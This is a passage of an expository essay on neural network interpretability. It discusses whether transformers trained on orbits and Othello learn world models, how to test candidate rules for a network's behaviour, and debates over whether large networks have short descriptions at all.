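The control makes it hard to believe that the network's predictions follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the control doesn't show this. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set, and a fixed network computes only one function. The five formulas look like unsuccessful short descriptions of that function, which a search might produce if no formula of the permitted length fits well.

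The results for Othello are also mixed. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that represents the game as boards should give such sequences the same outputs when it learns a new task from a few examples. On a measure of this where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. But the trained transformer was much better at learning which colour has more discs, with an accuracy of 95.6 per cent compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one, so it must have learned something useful about boards.

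The networks seem to retain mainly the part of the board that matters for the next move. When trained to output the whole board, they often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one. Their original task was to predict legal moves, which did not require them to distinguish between boards with the same legal moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the orbit network failed to learn Newton's law and attribute the failure to how it received coordinates. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens rather than an ordinary number, and before training, tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than any others. After training, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token's vector had an R squared of 0.86. Over a range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun), that implies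 a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate a force that depends on distance. This explains part of the failure, but the network's accurate forecasts suggest that it has more precise information about position in some other form. The researchers acknowledge that the map could be non-linear, in which case a linear reading would miss it.

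Their remedy has two parts. They give the network continuous coordinates, with some noise during training to stop small errors from accumulating, and limit how far back it can look. The limit matters because Newton's method needs only the last two positions:

$$r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2r(t) - r(t-\Delta t) + a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration towards the sun. Suppose the orbit is a circle of radius 1, in units where the acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), the formula gives (0.980, 0.199) as the next position, which is correct to three decimal places. Kepler's method would instead fit an ellipse to a longer record of positions and predict the next one from the ellipse.

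According to Liu and colleagues, transformers given a long history learn to fit ellipses, while those given a short history develop representations of the force. If so, two networks trained on the same orbits can need different descriptions even when both forecast well, as the clock and pizza networks did in modular addition. The result also means that the first study's finding applies to one way of presenting the data, not to transformers in general.

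Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most predictions were poor. But the instructions did not identify the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about what these models have learned about gravity and even weaker evidence about later models.

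### What to test before accepting a rule

A rule should first be tested on inputs that were not used to find it. If it matches the model on all n of these inputs, its true rate of disagreement is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 300 matches with no mismatches make a rate above 1 per cent unlikely. This bound applies only to inputs from the same source. The simplified bracket networks could have matched the originals on thousands of familiar strings and still failed on new patterns. Scoring the rule separately on each source, such as each programming language, reveals this kind of failure.

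Random inputs rarely show which of two similar rules better describes a model. If the rules agree on 99 per cent of ordinary text, only about 10 of 1,000 random examples can help decide between them. Every example can help if it is chosen because the rules disagree on it. The test of the "If … then" rule in GPT-2 small had hardly any such examples. For a bracket rule based on odd and even depths, such examples would be strings that go at least two levels deeper before returning. The strongest support for a rule comes from correctly predicting an unexpected mistake, as when Gao and colleagues used their averaging circuit to predict failures on long lists.

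Testing a claim about mechanism also requires intervening on the model. Researchers should use the rule to predict in advance which outputs will change and which will stay the same, because damaging almost any network makes it perform worse. Gonen and Goldberg's result is a reason to also check whether information removed from one place remains elsewhere. Researchers also need a control, so Sutter and colleagues repeated their test on untrained models. If a method finds the algorithm in untrained models too, finding it in the trained model is little evidence for the rule.

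Finally, a rule should fit the model better than other rules of the same length, since a long enough search will always find something that fits. If a program tries 10,000 unrelated rules on 20 examples, and each rule has a half chance of matching the model's yes-or-no output on each example, about two of them will match at least 18 of the 20. On 200 fresh examples, those two should match only about half the time, while a rule that captures a real regularity should continue to fit. For a fair comparison, each rule's length must include any translation from the network's activations into the rule's terms.

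Sometimes several rules of equal length pass every test. For the XOR network, the rules that pass give the same output for every input but describe different steps in between. Researchers can then report the outputs as established and the steps as unresolved, or look for an intervention for which the rules predict different results.

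## Whether large networks have any short description

A rule can pass every test for one behaviour and still cover only a tiny part of what a large model does. Researchers disagree about whether a short description of the rest is possible. They disagree partly about how networks work, and partly about how long a description may be and how many mistakes it may make.

### How much a network has to store

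*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly compact set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules for Go have a heavy tail, meaning that a player who knew any small number of them would still improve a great deal by learning the rest. They expect networks with a wider range of abilities to be even harder to compress.

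They support this partly with the number of possible games. If a game of Go has 800 moves and 100 plausible options for each, there are 10^1600 possible games, and they argue that knowledge that halves such a number is useless. But a rule of play applies at every move, so one that eliminates half the options each time reduces the number of games to about 10^1359. The number of possible inputs is also a poor guide to the length of a rule. A majority vote over 101 features has about 2.5 × 10^30 possible inputs, but one sentence describes it exactly.

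Lillicrap and Kording's better argument is that a network trained on the real world stores many facts that don't follow from one another. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often belong to children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. No general principle predicts all these facts, so a description that reproduces a model's answers about balloons has to include them.

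Suppose a model correctly answers a million unrelated yes-or-no questions, half of them with yes. A description that reproduces every answer needs about a million bits, or 125,000 characters of plain text. Allowing mistakes helps less than we might expect. If a description may be wrong a share p of the time, information theory gives the minimum number of bits per question as

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

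For p = 0.1 this is 0.53, so a description that is right 90 per cent of the time still needs more than half a million bits.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the website AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue from model size instead. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they reason, a far smaller model could probably do the same job.

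This comparison exaggerates the problem, because file size is only an upper limit on what the network has stored. The modular addition network has about 227,000 weights, but a short formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in its scores. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) cites a study in which as many as 95 per cent of a model's weights could be predicted from the other 5 per cent. However, the same redundancy would only reduce a one-terabyte language model to 50 gigabytes, which is still far longer than a paragraph. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks for recognising objects in photographs did not readily compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At 500 numbers a page, those would fill 200 pages, too many for a reader to learn much from them.

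### Interpolating between examples

*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) argues that large networks fit their training data directly instead of learning the simple rules behind it. With enough examples, a network can handle a new input by interpolation, treating it much like the similar inputs it has already seen. There is no reason to expect it to be right outside the range of those examples. For instance, "it squares its input" is a good description of Aytekin's small network for x² only within the training range.

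Hasson and colleagues use FaceNet, a network that recognises faces, as one of their main examples. It converts the 145,200 numbers in a photograph into 128, arranged so that pictures of the same person end up close together. It was trained on a set of 200 million photographs of 8 million people, and it also works well on people who were not in that set. They say the network would do worse on East Asian faces if its training set left them out. An accurate description would therefore have to include which faces the network was trained on, which a rule about eyes and noses would leave out.

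The interpolation view is not true of all networks. The modular addition network started with no information about which numbers are neighbours, but learned a method that also works for pairs that were not in its training data. Huang and colleagues could extract short programs only from those small transformers in their study that worked well beyond their training range. At least for tasks with an exact rule, having a short description seems to go together with working outside the training range.

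It is harder to say which view fits language models. Hasson and colleagues use GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, as another example of direct fit. But *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. GPT-2 can't have copied those structures whole, but it may still have interpolated, since a new structure can combine familiar pieces. Whether a sentence lies outside the training range depends on which similarities researchers count, whereas for strings of symbols they can define the range by length.

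Griffiths and colleagues think that rules and symbols describe the problem a network solves well, but not necessarily the process inside it. On this view, "the model follows English grammar" can be a useful account of its outputs even if no part of the network contains a grammar. They also point out that such accounts fail when changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone lead language models to respond unsafely to dangerous inputs. The rule "the model refuses dangerous requests" therefore has exceptions that someone considering only a request's meaning would not predict.

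### Computations without a shortcut

Some simple programs produce results that nobody can predict without running every step. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he argues that training usually finds computations of this kind that happen to give the right answers.

His evidence comes from grids of black and white cells. Each cell gets its colour from nearby cells in the row above, using one of two rules. Training chooses the rule for each position by repeatedly changing one position at random and keeping the change unless it makes the result worse. In one task, a pattern that starts from a single black cell has to die out after exactly 50 rows. In another, the grid has to compute a function with a few sudden jumps, and after 50,000 changes it computed a good approximation. Most of the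 solutions look random. For the 50-row task, a person can construct a simple solution by using one rule everywhere except at one well-chosen position, but training doesn't normally find it.

Training can therefore settle on a complicated-looking method when a simple one exists. But a computation that looks random may still have a shortcut. Few people looking at the modular addition network's weights one at a time would have guessed that it places numbers on circles. Wolfram's training method also lacks anything like weight decay, which removed the memorised answers from the modular addition network and left the short mechanism. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues also suggest that standard neural networks favour simple functions from the start, so random changes to a grid may be a poor guide to how these networks train.

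Even if Wolfram is right about the steps, the outputs can have a short description. For example, the jumping function is itself a short description of what the grid that computes it outputs. Irreducibility is therefore a much bigger problem for claims about mechanism than for claims about fidelity.

Wolfram says that every irreducible process still contains "pockets of computational reducibility", such as the simple laws that describe a gas made of many colliding molecules. He doubts that the pockets in neural networks will necessarily concern anything we want to know. He also thinks that networks forced to be understandable would probably lose much of their power. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues fit a milder version of this prediction, since they are easier to understand but need far more computation.

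### Patterns that allow exceptions

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has found such a description. His examples are pictures made of 900 dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, but random noise has changed some of them. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, so a noisy picture still contains a real pattern if some description of it takes fewer.

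The result depends on how we record the exceptions. Recording the position of one dot takes 10 bits, but recording many positions together can take fewer bits per dot. The table leaves out the few extra bits needed to state the pattern itself.

| Share of dots changed | Listing exceptions one by one | Most efficient code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
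| 50% | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

The stripes are still a real pattern after a quarter of the dots are changed, although a clumsy list of exceptions would hide it. The pattern is gone when half the dots are changed.

People may also ignore the exceptions. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Both make money if they allow for their error rates. Dennett sees no need to decide which pattern is the true one, because the better choice depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort a person can put into avoiding them.

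By this standard, large networks certainly have short descriptions of some of their behaviour. Sasaki and colleagues could predict how a model with 4 billion weights compares metric lengths from just two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, with an R squared of 0.817. If the errors follow a bell curve, this saves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-0.817} \approx 1.2$$

bits for every preference we want to record. A few fitted numbers would pay for themselves within a few hundred questions. Lillicrap and Kording could accept this without changing their minds, since they deny only that a compact description could do everything the network does.

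Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid switches on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, about 10^13 of these cells could form a chess-playing computer. Calculating every cell would be too slow to be practical, but anyone who knew that the pattern was playing chess could predict a lot by looking for good moves. So a system that is hard to understand cell by cell can have a simple description at a higher level. That description works here because a designer built a chess program into the pattern, and we can't assume that training produces patterns in a network that are as simple to describe.

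Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter standard than Dennett's lenient one. He argues that a system clearly has a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. The flexible translations of Sutter and colleagues could match an algorithm even to an untrained language model, but a large neural network did the translating, so Millhouse's standard would exclude them.

### Which details can be left out

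Critics of surrogates object that a simple model disagrees with the complex one on some inputs, so it offers a rationalisation instead of an explanation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses a reply by the philosopher Will Fleisher, who defends methods such as LIME as idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods that make a model simpler and are common in physics.

The ideal gas law, for example, ignores interactions between molecules, which hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature when the pressure is low and the temperature is high. Physicists can check this with a more exact equation, whose correction terms shrink toward zero under those conditions. They also know that the law fails at high pressure, where they use a different equation.

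This comparison shows that a description can be useful without being perfectly accurate, but not that any particular surrogate is a good idealisation. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres while those from farms travelled much further. The assumption saved computation but overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later dropped it. Sullivan concludes that leading methods that score the importance of features, or list the smallest changes that would reverse a decision, often fail as idealisations too.

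A good idealisation leaves out only what makes no difference to the question. A loan surrogate might agree with the model for 95 per cent of applicants and still leave out debt, which decides the other 5 per cent. The surrogate could be acceptable for estimating how many loans the bank will approve, but it would be useless to an applicant refused because of debt.

Lillicrap and Kording have another objection to the comparison with gases. A few numbers can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. The cells of a brain may each be unique and carry traces of a lifetime, and the weights of a trained network also store different things. This is a good objection for a network that stores many facts, but some networks are more like a gas. In the modular addition network that Yip and colleagues studied, the neurons for one frequency differ mainly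 in their starting angle, so an integral (the area under a curve) can replace their sum.

Hendrycks and Hiscott worry most about rare cases, because a compressed description keeps a model's main features but loses the exceptions, which are often where the dangers are. They recommend studying networks from the top down, as meteorologists study the weather without following each molecule. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns to change the model's behaviour.

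But a top-down description can lose exceptions just as easily. For example, gender in word vectors was described as a direction, but removing that direction left most of the gender information in place. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore disputing where to look for short descriptions, not whether useful ones exist.

They also argue from the record of research that works upwards from neurons and circuits. In 2023, for example, researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-weight model involved in one task, and those parts did the task less well when its format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. These results show that the methods took a lot of work and were fragile. They are weaker evidence that no simple description exists, because a search can also fail when it looks for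 the wrong kind of description. About three months after the essay, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of successes was rising fast, though he works in the field himself. The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted in 2026 are a further success, but only for small networks.

### Compressible does not mean short

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks should contain structure worth extracting, and they define structure as compressibility. For example, an equation and a starting point are enough to describe all the positions of an ideal pendulum. In their account, the world has such structure, training data reflect it, and a network does well on new data to the extent that it has learned or approximated it. They further assume that people could understand what the network has learned. They call this assumption the Principle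 of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture on which their field depends.

The argument shows that a network which does well on new inputs can't be only a list of its training answers, but it doesn't show that the network has a short description. GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes of text, and its weights take up about 6 gigabytes at four bytes each. A description ten times shorter than the weights would still take up about 600 megabytes, which is too long for anyone to read in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can therefore be right that such networks have structure, even if Lillicrap and Kording are right about how long a description has to be.

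Much of the remaining disagreement is about standards. Lillicrap and Kording require a description that would let people write a powerful network directly in code, without training it. Dennett requires only a description that is shorter than a complete list. Each side can accept the other's examples, and Lillicrap and Kording agree that a rough model of how the brain controls eye movements might be useful for prediction.

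Other disagreements are factual, so experiments could change people's minds. Hasson and colleagues would have to revise their view if large language models turned out to follow rules that hold far outside their training data. Wolfram's view would be hard to defend if researchers kept finding short mechanisms in networks that had looked random. The claim about heavy tails is also factual, and it matters most for how long a description has to be.

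### An estimate of the number of rules

Michaud and colleagues proposed a way to calculate this in 2023, which they call the quantization model. It assumes that a network's abilities consist of separate skills, that the network learns the most frequently used ones first, and that each missing skill costs about the same whenever the network needs it. It also assumes that the skill in position k on the list has a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive number. The error left after the first n skills is then

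$$E(n) \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(a+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

To halve the error, n has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/a). If a is 0.1, that is 2^10, or 1,024. Someone who had described 100 skills would need to describe 102,400 to halve the remaining error, and about 105 million to halve it again. With one skill per line and 50 lines to a page, the first halving would lengthen the description from two pages to about 2,000.

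If the list of skills never ends, the same formula also gives the share of all uses that a description covers:

| Skills described | Share of uses covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 102,400 | 70% |
| about 6 billion | 90% |

Under these assumptions, a few rules would describe a quarter of what the model does, but no readable list would describe most of it. Word statistics fit language models less well as the models grow, which is consistent with such a tail, but other explanations are possible.

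The figures are very sensitive to a. If a were 0.5, halving the error would take four times as many skills, and if it were 0.05, about a million times as many. A skill in the model also need not correspond to one rule in a description. One sentence covers all 1,036 line patterns in Othello, although the network has separate neurons for separate squares. The estimate is far too high if many skills share a structure like this, and too low if a typical skill takes a page to explain.

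Michaud and colleagues tested the model on artificial tasks made of many separate parity problems, where it worked well. This was a fair test of the mathematics but not of the main assumption, because they had built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data. For language models, they grouped predictions that push the weights in similar directions during training and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes roughly followed the expected curve, a result they presented as tentative. The groups depend on the method used to form them, so nobody yet knows whether a language model's abilities come in separate units. The estimate is best read as an illustration of how long a description a heavy tail would require.

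### Describing how the network was made

Lillicrap and Kording suggest describing a network by how it came about: its architecture (how the neurons connect), its objective (what training rewards), and its learning rule (how the weights change). For a network that recognises objects, these can fit into fewer than 100 lines of code. People who understand the code can also adapt it to other tasks, which is difficult with only a list of trained weights.

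The training data make up most of this description's length. Lindsay asks whether we are "doomed to carry around the full ImageNet dataset", which has over a million photographs, or whether a set of statistics could replace it. Averages and pairwise statistics would not be enough, since Belrose and colleagues found that networks come to depend on more complex statistics as they train. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text would make its description several times longer than its weights.

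Some networks need no outside data. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. The rules of Go, the training code and the starting value for the random numbers would in principle be enough to reproduce its weights exactly. A network that plays Go better than any human therefore has a very short and perfectly faithful description. But using this description to predict a single move means repeating the whole training run. This is why research on compact proofs counts the computation needed to check an explanation. It is also why "incompressible" doesn't quite describe what makes the trained network hard to understand.

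A description of the training process can explain a model's failures and suggest fixes. FaceNet, for example, would do badly on faces missing from its training set, and adding them could help. But the description usually doesn't show which method a particular network learned. Zhong and colleagues had to look inside trained networks to distinguish the clock and pizza methods of addition. Similarly, someone refused a loan by a model could read all the training code and every record in the dataset and still not know whether a missed payment or debt led to the refusal.
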